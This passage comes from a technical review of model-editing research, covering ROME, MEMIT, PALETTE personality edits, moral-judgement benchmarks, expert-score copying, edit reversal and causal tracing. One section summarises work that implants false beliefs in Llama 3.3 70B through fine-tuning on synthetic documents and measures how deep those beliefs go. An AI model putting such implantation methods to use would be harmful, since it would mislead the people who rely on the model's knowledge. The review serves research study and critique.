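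GPT-4 wrote the data, which cover four ethical theories (deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism). Each theory has 30 broad actions, such as "Keeping promises", and ten specific variations on each, for 300 specific actions per theory. Every edit comes with ten rewordings of the relation, ten of the action and ten prompts about other actions.

Ripa and Davies ran the experiments on GPT-2 XL in 2024 and took ROME's key from the last token of the action phrase. They compared ROME with fine-tuning of one layer, LoRA, and two methods that don't change the model's weights. Of these two, SERAC passes relevant questions to a second model, and IKE puts demonstrations of the edit into the prompt. Their reliability score is a stricter version of CounterFact's efficacy because it requires the new judgement to be the model's most probable answer. These are the averages over all 1,200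 specific actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better in the last column.

| Method | Reliability | Relation reworded | Action reworded | Change in neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.0027 |

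ROME's edits mostly survived when "cheating demonstrates" was reworded as "cheating showcases", but mostly failed when "cheating" was reworded as "committing academic dishonesty". Scores were similar across the four theories, ranging from 0.74 to 0.85 on reworded relations and from 0.23 to 0.30 on reworded actions. Ripa and Davies attribute the gap to the choice of subject, since a reworded action no longer contains the phrase that supplied the key.

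The leakage formula supports them. The relation comes after the action, so rewording the relation cannot alter the key, and the edited layer still writes the full change. The drop from 1.00 to 0.79 must then come from the value, which the gradient search fitted to one linking verb. Rewording the action produces a different key, so the layer writes only part of the change.

CounterFact has no equivalent of the harder test, because its paraphrases all repeat the subject's name. They correspond to the reworded relations in CounterMoral. Edits to facts fail similarly when the subject is reworded. *Keys to Robust Edits* reports that an edit about Slovenia often fails for "Republic of Slovenia". It also found that rewording a subject generally lowered its whitened similarity to the edited key in Llama 2 from 1.0 to below 0.4. If the whitened keys have about the same length, such a rewording receives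 less than 40% of the change.

This weakens another suggestion by Ripa and Davies, that LoRA's lead may mean models spread moral reasoning more widely over their parameters than they do factual knowledge. The trigger alone could explain the lead, because LoRA trains on the examples without tying the change to one token's key, while ROME has trouble with reworded subjects even when the edit is a plain fact. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare ROME and LoRA in the same model on facts with reworded subjects.

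Ripa and Davies also used MEMIT to write all 300 judgements for a theory at once. It scored 0.93 on reliability, 0.80 on reworded relations and 0.26 on reworded actions. Spreading the change over several layers did not help with reworded actions, which is unsurprising since every layer takes its key from the same phrase. A larger model helped somewhat, with ROME scoring 0.47 on reworded actions in Llama 2 7B and 0.30 in GPT-2 XL when tested on the broad actions alone. Scores on reworded relations were almost the same in both models. The larger model's keys may depend more on meaning and less on wording, but Ripa and Davies did not measure them.

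The neighbourhood test hardly separates the five methods. For an edit that changes the model's judgement of stealing from a store, the neighbours include smuggling goods, forging documents and evading taxes. The score is the average change in the probability of the answer, and it is below 0.003 for every method. Ripa and Davies first used the standard check, whether the answer stays the same, but all the methods scored identically. They acknowledge that both the measure and the prompts are limited.

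One likely problem is that many different words could follow "is seen as", so any particular judgement starts with a small probability. If "criminal" had a probability of 0.1%, an edit that eliminated it would score only 0.001. In another of their checks, the original and new judgements in care ethics and virtue ethics were about equally probable before any edit, with little variation, as they would be if both probabilities were close to zero. This result also suggests that many of these edits had no firm judgement to overturn.

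The neighbours are also a poor test of whether the edit spreads to other phrases. ROME takes the key for "Stealing from a store" at the word "store", so the edit is most likely to spread to harmless phrases with the same ending, such as "Buying bread from a store". A neighbour such as tax evasion belongs to the same moral category but shares none of the wording.

### The pronoun "I"

Work on personality began with single topics as the trigger. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of 2,000 topics, such as the band Coldplay. An edit should give the model a neurotic opinion of Coldplay, for example, and leave its opinions on other topics alone. The study did not include ROME or MEMIT. MEND, the only method it tested that changes the model's own weights, could not always produce fluent text. Even a perfect edit of this kind would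 change how the model talks about only one topic, so it would not give the model a neurotic personality in general.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose a much wider trigger in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*. Their method, PALETTE, treats statements about oneself as if they were facts. One prompt contains a question about whether emotional resonance or factual arguments are more persuasive, followed by "I usually feel more persuaded by". The subject of the edit is "I" and the target is "factual". Each personality takes twelve such edits. In almost all the published samples the subject is "I" or "me", though one uses "facts".

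The questions come from an online version of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people on four two-way scales, such as Thinking versus Feeling. Hwang and colleagues used r-ROME, the corrected implementation from *Rebuilding ROME*, to write the answers into the model at a single layer. Twelve edits to Qwen-2.5-1.5B took about 27 seconds.

The edited models replied to remarks from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional experiences, and GPT-4o estimated what share of each reply expressed each side of the scale. In this table, "edited" means PALETTE without a personality prompt, and "prompted" means the original model with an instruction to display the trait.

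| Target | Qwen original | Qwen edited | Qwen prompted | Mistral original | Mistral edited | Mistral prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.410 | 0.524 | 0.716 | 0.476 | 0.485 | 0.699 |
| Introversion | 0.560 | 0.636 | 0.560 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| Intuition | 0.420 | 0.521 | 0.756 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.823 |
| Sensing | 0.580 | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.794 |
| Feeling | 0.635 | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.619 | 0.664 | 0.786 |
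| Thinking | 0.365 | 0.620 | 0.305 | 0.381 | 0.444 | 0.585 |
| Perceiving | 0.492 | 0.547 | 0.578 | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.711 |
| Judging | 0.508 | 0.634 | 0.549 | 0.506 | 0.545 | 0.780 |

Every score moved in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. Thinking in Qwen rose by more than 25 points, while Extraversion in Mistral-7B rose by less than one. The average gain was about 12 points in Qwen and 5 in Mistral. Prompting did better than editing on three of the eight targets in Qwen and on all eight in Mistral. The large gain for Thinking partly reflects a bad prompt, since telling Qwen to display that trait lowered its score below its starting value. Editing and prompting together gave the highest score in every case.

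PALETTE does better in other comparisons. Hwang and colleagues put the same twelve questions and answers into Qwen's prompt as examples, which produced lower scores than the edits for all eight targets. Fine-tuning on 10,000 to 23,000 labelled samples per scale beat the twelve edits on five of eight targets in Qwen and four of eight in Mistral.

Hwang and colleagues also claim that PALETTE makes a personality robust, meaning that a prompt for the opposite trait influences the edited model less. Their robustness score is 1 divided by the distance between the trait score and 0.5, so a model with no leaning gets the highest score, and one that kept a strong leaning towards its edited personality would score lower. The result may show that the edit weakens the effect of a prompt, but it doesn't show that the intended personality persists.

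The MEMIT version of PALETTE was weaker than the r-ROME version in all 16 comparisons. In Qwen it even lowered Sensing from 0.580 to 0.521 and Judging from 0.508 to 0.486. Hwang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT generalises too rigidly for personality, which depends heavily on context. A simpler explanation for the smaller gains is that MEMIT writes only part of the change at each key, but that would not explain why these two scores moved in the wrong direction.

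### PALETTE's capability checks

Hwang and colleagues checked whether the edits harmed Qwen in other ways. They had GPT-4o rate the replies for naturalness and coherence on a five-point scale, and they tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Naturalness | Coherence | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.08 | 4.06 | 0.14 |
| Edited for Perceiving | 3.64 | 3.78 | 0.10 |
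| Other seven edited versions | 3.99–4.14 | 4.05–4.42 | 0.12–0.14 |

They call the differences on HumanEval negligible, but six of the eight edited models scored below the original and none scored above it. The fall from 0.14 to 0.10 means about 16 solved problems instead of 23. Because the original model solved so few problems, the test is not very sensitive, and a small decline could be chance or a sign of a larger loss. The checks did not cover factual knowledge or instruction following.

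A second table gives the results for Mistral-7B, but all 27 figures are identical to those for Qwen. Two models of such different size would not match to the second decimal place on every measure, so the table is probably a copying error, and the published figures support the decline only in Qwen. Hwang and colleagues rely on the table when they argue that the weak results for Perceiving are common to language models and reflect a clash between that trait's open-ended style and the structured answers models learn to give.

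### How far a key from "I" reaches

The key at an "I" token reflects both the word itself and whatever text attention has brought in from earlier in the prompt, which for PALETTE is a questionnaire item. The part that comes from the word itself is common to every "I", so any first-person sentence shares it with the edit, whatever the sentence is about.

Suppose that a and b are equally long and that the contexts otherwise have nothing in common. Each edit then leaks 50% to an unrelated first-person sentence. The twelve value vectors differ, but they presumably share a component, a general tendency towards words like "factual" and "numbers". After one edit, an unrelated "I" receives half of this shared component. Each further edit adds half of what is still missing, so the total reaches 75% after two edits and 94% after four. Twelve questionnaire answers could therefore change the model's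 tone in general, even in sentences such as "I have attached the invoice", where nobody wanted the change.

This calculation is an inference from the formula, because Hwang and colleagues did not report how similar their keys were. Their results for different numbers of edits roughly fit the calculation. On the four targets they tested, four edits gave between about half and nine tenths of the gain from twelve. With sixteen edits, all four scores were lower than with twelve.

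Interference between edits may explain that last drop. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when several factual edits share one subject. In GPT-J, two such edits had nearly identical keys (cosine similarity approached 1), and MEMIT's first edit succeeded much less often than when the second edit had a different subject. This happened whether they made the edits together or one after the other. ROME had the same problem in their wider tests on three models. Answers about neighbouring subjects did not get worse, so the damage fell mainly on the other edits.

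PALETTE's edits should interfere less than these, because a different question precedes each "I". In one of its results, editing Qwen for Introversion and Thinking together even gave slightly higher values (0.665 and 0.652) than editing for each trait alone.

Hwang and colleagues describe PALETTE as a change to the model's "internal self-representations", but their own examples leave room for doubt. In one, a person writes about having had a good day at work and settling down in front of the television. The model edited for Thinking replies that this is an interesting perspective and asks what the person likes to watch. The reply contains no "I" or "me", but the person's remark does. The edited matrix processes the user's words as well as the model's own, so the edit may have acted on the user's "I". Attention may already have marked who is speaking before the text reaches that matrix, in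 which case the two kinds of "I" would have less similar keys. Repeating the twelve edits with "she" as the subject would show whether the first person matters, but Hwang and colleagues did not try this.

The edits may have run without C⁻¹, even though the paper's formula contains it. The published settings list "mom2_adjustment" as false, and the name appears to refer to the second moment of the keys, which is C. Omitting C⁻¹ would be equivalent to setting C to the identity matrix. In the toy example of the previous section, this change moved leakage from the key that shared a rare feature to the key that shared a common one. First-person pronouns are rare in Wikipedia, so with C computed from Wikipedia, the leak would concentrate on first-person text. Without C, more of it would go to tokens that share only common features with "I", such as other short words in a similar position.

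### Narrow and wide triggers

Each substitute shares most of its key with a different set of sentences:

| Substitute | Where the edit should take effect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topic name | Sentences that name the topic | The same attitude to any other topic |
| Word in a statement | Statements that contain the word | The same claim with a synonym |
| Action phrase | Statements about the action in those words | The same action in other words |
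| "I" or "me" | Possibly all first-person text | Text with no first-person word |

It is hard to choose a subject for an edit meant to make a model disapprove of lying. With "Hiding a diagnosis from a patient" as the subject, the edit would probably not change what the model says about a dealer who winds back an odometer or an employee who invents a reference. One could add an edit for each, but there is no end to the possible lies. A longer subject does not solve this. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a summary of a whole moral scenario as the subject, but this only describes one situation more fully. With "I" as the subject, the edit could affect the model's own comments on all three lies, but also its comments on unrelated topics such as the weather.

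Making the change larger is a poor substitute for a better key. According to *Keys to Robust Edits*, an edit carries over to a rewording only if the leakage multiplied by the change in value is enough to overturn the old answer. At a leakage of 40%, the change would have to be two and a half times as large as the original wording needs. An unrelated sentence with a leakage of 20% would then shift by half of the original change. Updates of that size can also destabilise the model. *Keys to Robust Edits* also reports keys that cover many rewordings of the same subject, so a key could plausibly stand for a concept.

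## The target: writing a next word compared with writing a lasting tendency

The key determines where an edit takes effect, and the value determines what it does there. ROME and MEMIT search for a value that makes one short string likely after one prompt, such as "Paris" after "The Space Needle is located in". PALETTE uses the same search with targets such as "factual".

For a fact, this target almost fully describes what the edit should do. "Paris" is the only right word, it comes straight after the prompt, and it completes the statement. ROME's search can stop once its loss falls to 0.05, which gives "Paris" a probability of about 95% (e^−0.05 ≈ 0.95). A probability that high does no harm when only one word is right.

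Suppose someone wants a model to disapprove when a user admits to lying, and chooses "No" as the target. Before the edit, "No" opens 10% of replies, other disapproving openings account for 30%, and approving ones for 60%. If the edit raises "No" to 95% and the rest keep their relative proportions, the other disapproving openings fall from 30% to under 2%. The edit makes the other ways to disapprove rare without ensuring disapproval, because a reply that begins with "No" can still approve, as in "No problem, everyone does it".

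A longer target does not solve this. The log-probability of a string is a sum with one term for each token:

log P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ | p) = log P(t₁ | p) + log P(t₂ | p, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If the target is a forty-word reprimand, most terms in the loss depend on grammar and the details of the case, so the search would mainly fit the wording. Each term is computed as if the model had already written all the earlier words of the target, so the loss doesn't cover a reply that opens differently but still ends in disapproval.

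An edit with a one-word target can also shift the tone of the whole reply. PALETTE's edits did this, presumably because a vector that promotes "factual" also promotes related words. But the loss does not measure the shift in tone, so the search for the vector does not control its size.

### Tests that stop where the target stops

The usual tests of editing miss the same problem. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared them with the way researchers normally score question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public collections, and wrote the correct answers into models that had got them wrong. For each test, they made one edit to a fresh copy of the model.

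One question asks whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. The usual test uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding words. It checks whether the model writes "Horacio", then inserts "Horacio" regardless of what the model wrote and checks whether the model writes "Coppola" next. It ignores anything the model would write beyond the length of the correct answer. In the stricter test, the question comes with task instructions, the model continues from its own words until it reaches a natural stopping point, and a second language model judges the whole answer.

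Editing methods averaged about 96% on the usual test. On the stricter one, six methods averaged 38.5% in Llama 2 7B. ROME and MEMIT scored above that average, which was lowered by GRACE (1%) and WISE (22%), methods that add memory modules to the model. ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5% and MEMIT from 92.9% to 55.2%. ROME fell much less on CounterFact, from 99.6% to 83.6%.

Yang and colleagues then varied the test one part at a time, on 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Their results can be put in a sequence in which each row keeps the changes above it:

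| Change to the test | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Add task instructions | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Let the model write until it stops | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing, which supplies the answer's earlier words, and truncation, which cuts the output off at the right length. For ROME, truncation was by far the larger cause. It raised the score by 23 points with task instructions and 48 without, compared with about 8 and 2 for teacher forcing. Teacher forcing makes no difference when the answer is one token, because there are no earlier words to supply.

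After the correct answer, the edited models often repeated themselves or added mistakes. Asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's full name three times in a row. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day, then claimed that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The edit may cause some of the repetition, because later tokens can still attend to the edited vector at the subject and the loss doesn't cover text after the target. But Llama 3 8B is a base model, without the training that teaches chat models to stop after an answer, so some of the rambling may be unrelated to the edit.

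Truncating a reply removes the text where a tendency would show. CounterMoral's reliability score has this weakness because it covers only the judgement that follows the prompt, whereas PALETTE's evaluation covers whole replies.

### Overfitting to the target string

The edited model may also write the target where it makes no sense. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT, then asked questions that depended on the new fact but had a different answer. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, they would ask which college the founder of Microsoft attended, a question to which "Steve Jobs" cannot be the answer.

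Before any edit, the target string had an average probability of 0.27% on such questions. MEMIT raised it to 25.8% and ROME to 41.0%. ROME also raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the models made some use of the new fact, but the correct answer was more probable than the target in only 35% of cases.

The results were even worse for other questions about the same subject, such as when Microsoft was founded. ROME raised the probability of the target from 0.6% to 54.2% and lowered that of the correct answer from 7.0% to 1.8%. When the question kept the relation but changed the subject, as in who founded Amazon, the target's probability rose only from 0.3% to 2.5%. A key taken from the subject would produce this pattern. CounterFact's specificity prompts miss the large damage to other facts about the edited subject.

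Zhang and colleagues found that adding paraphrases of the edit to MEMIT's search made the overfitting worse, while adding other facts about the subject reduced it. Their own method, Learn the Inference, runs the unedited model with the new fact in the prompt and records the next-word probabilities and the internal state at the subject. It then searches for a value that both matches these and promotes the target. With ROME on GPT-J, this cut the target's probability on the indirect questions from 41.0% to 11.1%, while the correct answer kept nearly all of its gain. Generalisation to paraphrases fell from 99.3% to 96.3%.

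This remedy might suit behaviour better than the original search. Its target includes a full set of next-word probabilities, which could come from an unedited model instructed to disapprove of lying. "No", "That" and "Honestly" would then all keep their share of the probability. Zhang and colleagues tested the remedy only on facts.

The overfitting is still detectable in the weights of more recent models. Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of a model to output an edit's target given only the edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. On ROME edits outside the training set, its accuracy was 99.4% for GPT-2 XL and 91.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. For kinds of relation absent from the training data, accuracy was 99.7% and 87.5%. Youssef and colleagues attribute this mainly to the excessive probability that edits give their targets.

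### Copying an expert's scores

Scoring fits the format unusually well, because the model's whole answer can be one number. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as a particular expert would. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored product ideas based on patents on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and the reasons for their scores on a few example proposals.

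Lin and colleagues compared LoRA, AlphaEdit (a descendant of MEMIT), and prompting with and without examples of the expert's scores. The table gives the percentage of scores on held-out proposals that matched the expert's exactly. In AlphaEdit's main column, the edit uses only the expert's background. The last two columns show the change in percentage points from adding the expert's criteria, or both the criteria and the reasons.

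| Expert | Prompt, no examples | Prompt, examples | LoRA | AlphaEdit | Criteria added | Criteria and reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
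| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |

Across all predictions, exact agreement rose from 17.9% with the plain prompt to 27.9% with AlphaEdit, and the share of scores that were off by two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%. AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five experts, by at most 4.9 points, but LoRA did better for the other four, by up to 25.6 points.

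Lin and colleagues conclude that editing works for small corrections, when the expert's scores are already close to the model's, and that larger shifts need fine-tuning. Their table only partly supports this. AlphaEdit produced no gain for expert A, who was closest to the unedited model, but gains of 21 and 24 points for experts C and I, who started far from it. LoRA's largest win was for expert D, who was far from the model, but its second largest was for expert B, who was among the closest.

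Agreement can also rise without the model taking on an expert's judgement. On innovativeness, the unedited model matched the experts only 1.2% of the time. Random guessing on any short scale would do better, so the model must have been giving scores that the experts hardly ever gave. An edit that moved the model towards an expert's most frequent score would raise agreement without changing how the model weighs a proposal. A rule that always gives the expert's most frequent score would be a useful comparison, but Lin and colleagues do not report one.

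The effect of adding edits fits this simpler explanation. A single edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%. The average peaked at 25.4% after six edits, and further edits brought no consistent gain. Average gains from a single edit ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points, depending on the example used. The nine AlphaEdit scores in the table average 29.4%, which is higher than the 25.4% peak, and Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference. Choosing the best number of edits separately for each expert would produce such a gap, and if they used the test proposals to choose, the table overstates AlphaEdit's accuracy.

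The gains also varied by dimension. At the best number of edits, accuracy rose by 26 points on technical validity, 21 on market size and 8 on specificity, but by less than 6 on innovativeness, need validity and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues suggest that editing works better when the evidence is in the proposal's text. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because they also list it among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge.

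### Why the experts' criteria did not help

Adding the experts' stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of an expert's judgement may be tacit, so no written rule captures it. Alternatively, they suggest, the criteria may be rationalisations, because the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring and may have described reasons that played little part at the time.

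Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some proposals about three months later to see how stable the scores were. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25.0% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The paper does not give the number of scores, but three, two and three out of eight would produce these percentages, so the sample may have been tiny. The result also concerns changes of mind more than rationalisation, since an expert whose scores drift could still describe the original criteria accurately. No score changed by more than one point, so this instability cannot explain why the edited model missed by two or more in 41.6% of cases.

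The editing method may be at fault. AlphaEdit has to write everything as key-value pairs, and a paragraph of criteria has no obvious subject or one-word target. Lin and colleagues report the effect of the criteria only when they were edited into the model. If the same criteria helped when they were given in the prompt, the problem would lie with the edit. If they did not help there either, the experts' descriptions would be the more likely cause.

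### Replacing an association or overriding it

An edit might replace what the model had learned, or it might leave the old association in place and override it with a stronger signal. If an edit only overrides a behavioural tendency, that tendency can return wherever the new signal is weak.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a set of weights on which many different edits depend. They trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix, across 3,000 factual edits. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The training loss favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and left the model's other predictions alone. They then applied the mask to edits that had played no part in the training:

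| Method and model | Weights set to zero (%) | Original answer beats new one (%) | Same top word as before the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

For MEMIT, the mask covered only one of the edited layers. Training could not have fitted the mask to the original answers in the test, so the models must still have had some way of producing them. However, the test edits used the same ten relations as the training edits, and the mask might do worse on other relations.

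Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the original one before the edit. Later attention layers amplified this contribution, while later MLP layers changed little. The mask removed the amplification. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the retrieval of an old fact without erasing it. This would help explain why an edit to a country's capital often fails to change related answers.

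They also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits therefore succeeded without the shared weights, even though they call these weights necessary for editing.

The reversals show that a successful ROME edit does not remove the old association from the model as a whole, but they do not show that the old fact survives in the edited matrix. Hochman and colleagues found that a model can often retrieve a fact through a different set of layers, so breaking the edit may let those layers supply the answer.

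Youssef and colleagues undo edits by deleting the largest rank-one pieces of the edited matrix. This needs no training or knowledge of the edit, but it works less well in some models. It restored up to 94.5% of the original outputs in GPT-2 XL but at most 62.9% in Qwen2.5. After they deleted the 15 largest pieces, Qwen2.5 still gave the new answer in 24.5% of cases, and in about 13% it gave neither the new answer nor the original one.

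All these reversals concern facts. If behavioural edits work the same way, a model edited to condemn lying would keep its old tolerance of lying, which would reappear when a user described a lie in words that produced a different key.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

An edited model may repeat a claim without using it anywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for how far a model goes beyond repeating a claim. The paper tests whether the claim affects related tasks, whether it survives challenge, and whether the model's internal states represent it much as they represent true statements.

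One of their false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To test its effect on related tasks, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test whether the model kept to the claim when challenged, they told it that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. For the internal test, they used a probe, a simple classifier that separates true from false statements based on the model's internal states.

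Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the fine-tuning, another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts set in a world where the claim was true. The training data combined these with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

AlphaEdit did poorly on every measure. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents used the claim and usually defended it, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. One of these models was trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It applied that law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find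 mistakes in a text.

The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because each claim came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. Slocum and colleagues had to break these into single sentences, each with a subject and a target. If a sentence is only that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48%, nothing links it to the rest of the story. Adding the year, the state and the topic makes the link, but then the key also reflects those extra words and becomes noisy. Using more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently improve the results. A description of a behavioural disposition would be at least as hard to split up this way.

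Training used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per claim, which cost roughly $80 to generate with the model used most often, whereas a single ROME edit on a small model takes seconds.

The documents worked because they were varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of texts at 40,000 and changed only how many different instructions had produced them. Paraphrases of one description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on the indirect tasks. Most tests of editing use direct questions, so they would not have shown this difference.

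Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents alone also sometimes brought up the implanted claim where it did not belong. One that had learned a false history of the ALS drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in web text and starting each synthetic document with a special marker made this less common but did not eliminate it.

Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and say they did not study normative beliefs. Synthetic conversations worked about as well as documents, as long as the training covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Conversations are a natural way to teach a tendency because they can show it in many situations and wordings.

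Rank-one changes can produce a strong belief if they are trained on enough varied text, so the small size of a ROME edit does not seem to be the main obstacle to a deep belief. When Slocum and colleagues restricted the LoRA additions to rank one, a single pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes produced strong belief again. However, LoRA usually changes many layers, while ROME changes only one, so location could still account for part of the difference.

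## Where in the network the edit is made

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit for facts. They corrupted the subject in the prompt and looked for the hidden states that restored the right answer.

Causal tracing doesn't suit a disposition, such as a model's attitude to lying, because the prompt contains no name that an experimenter could corrupt to remove only that attitude. If a user describes a doctor who hides a diagnosis, adding noise to "hides" would remove the lie as well as the attitude, and adding noise to the whole prompt would remove everything. There is also no single answer whose probability could be restored. An experimenter could trace the probability of "No" instead, but would learn only which layers lead to that word.

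Losing causal tracing would matter more if it were a good guide for facts. Research since 2023 suggests that it is a poor one.

### Tracing does not predict which layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact is easier to edit at the layers where tracing finds it. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the last. For each fact and layer they recorded two numbers:

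- The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when five neighbouring MLP outputs, centred on that layer, get their clean values back.
- The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. An edit that takes "Paris" from 20% to 60% scores 0.5.

Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would succeed. At ROME's usual layer for GPT-J (layer 6, counting from one), the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that MEMIT edits, yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%.

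That high score also weakens the experiment. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variance to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or the zsRE dataset.

They also changed the task to make it more like tracing. In one version they erased the true answer by minimising its probability, and in another they made it more probable. The closest match, Fact Forcing, required the model to give the true answer even when the subject carried the same noise as in a trace. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained. The erasure result is the most relevant to behaviour, since making a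 model less toxic is more like erasing something than inserting a fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, because swapping layers usually damages a transformer badly. Hochman and colleagues found that different sets of layers can retrieve the same fact, which makes their suggestion more plausible. Tracing was still a good guide to which token to edit, since ROME works better at the last subject token than at others.

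### Later evidence on facts and rules

Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, but tracing effects averaged over many facts can still identify a good region to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. The rank correlation between tracing effect and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already declined.

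Trying the layers one by one gives better results. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models with r-ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best overall. On most datasets a single layer was nearly as good, usually with over 95% accuracy on the edited prompt. WikiBio had the largest gaps, and there tracing did much worse than either:

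| How the layer was chosen (WikiBio) | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| By causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Best single layer for all facts | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |

The result in the middle row is somewhat inflated because Datta and colleagues picked that layer using the test facts, but they report that a layer picked on separate facts also works well. They also propose a method that uses less compute, estimating the best layer from gradients without making any edits. Trial and error would suit edits to behaviour better than tracing does, because it needs a way to score the edited model but doesn't need a subject to corrupt.

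The result of a trace can also depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence around the name, and the same kind of fact about the Space Needle to layer 14 or 18. These are only two facts, but rewording a sentence without changing its subject should not move a stored fact by eight layers.

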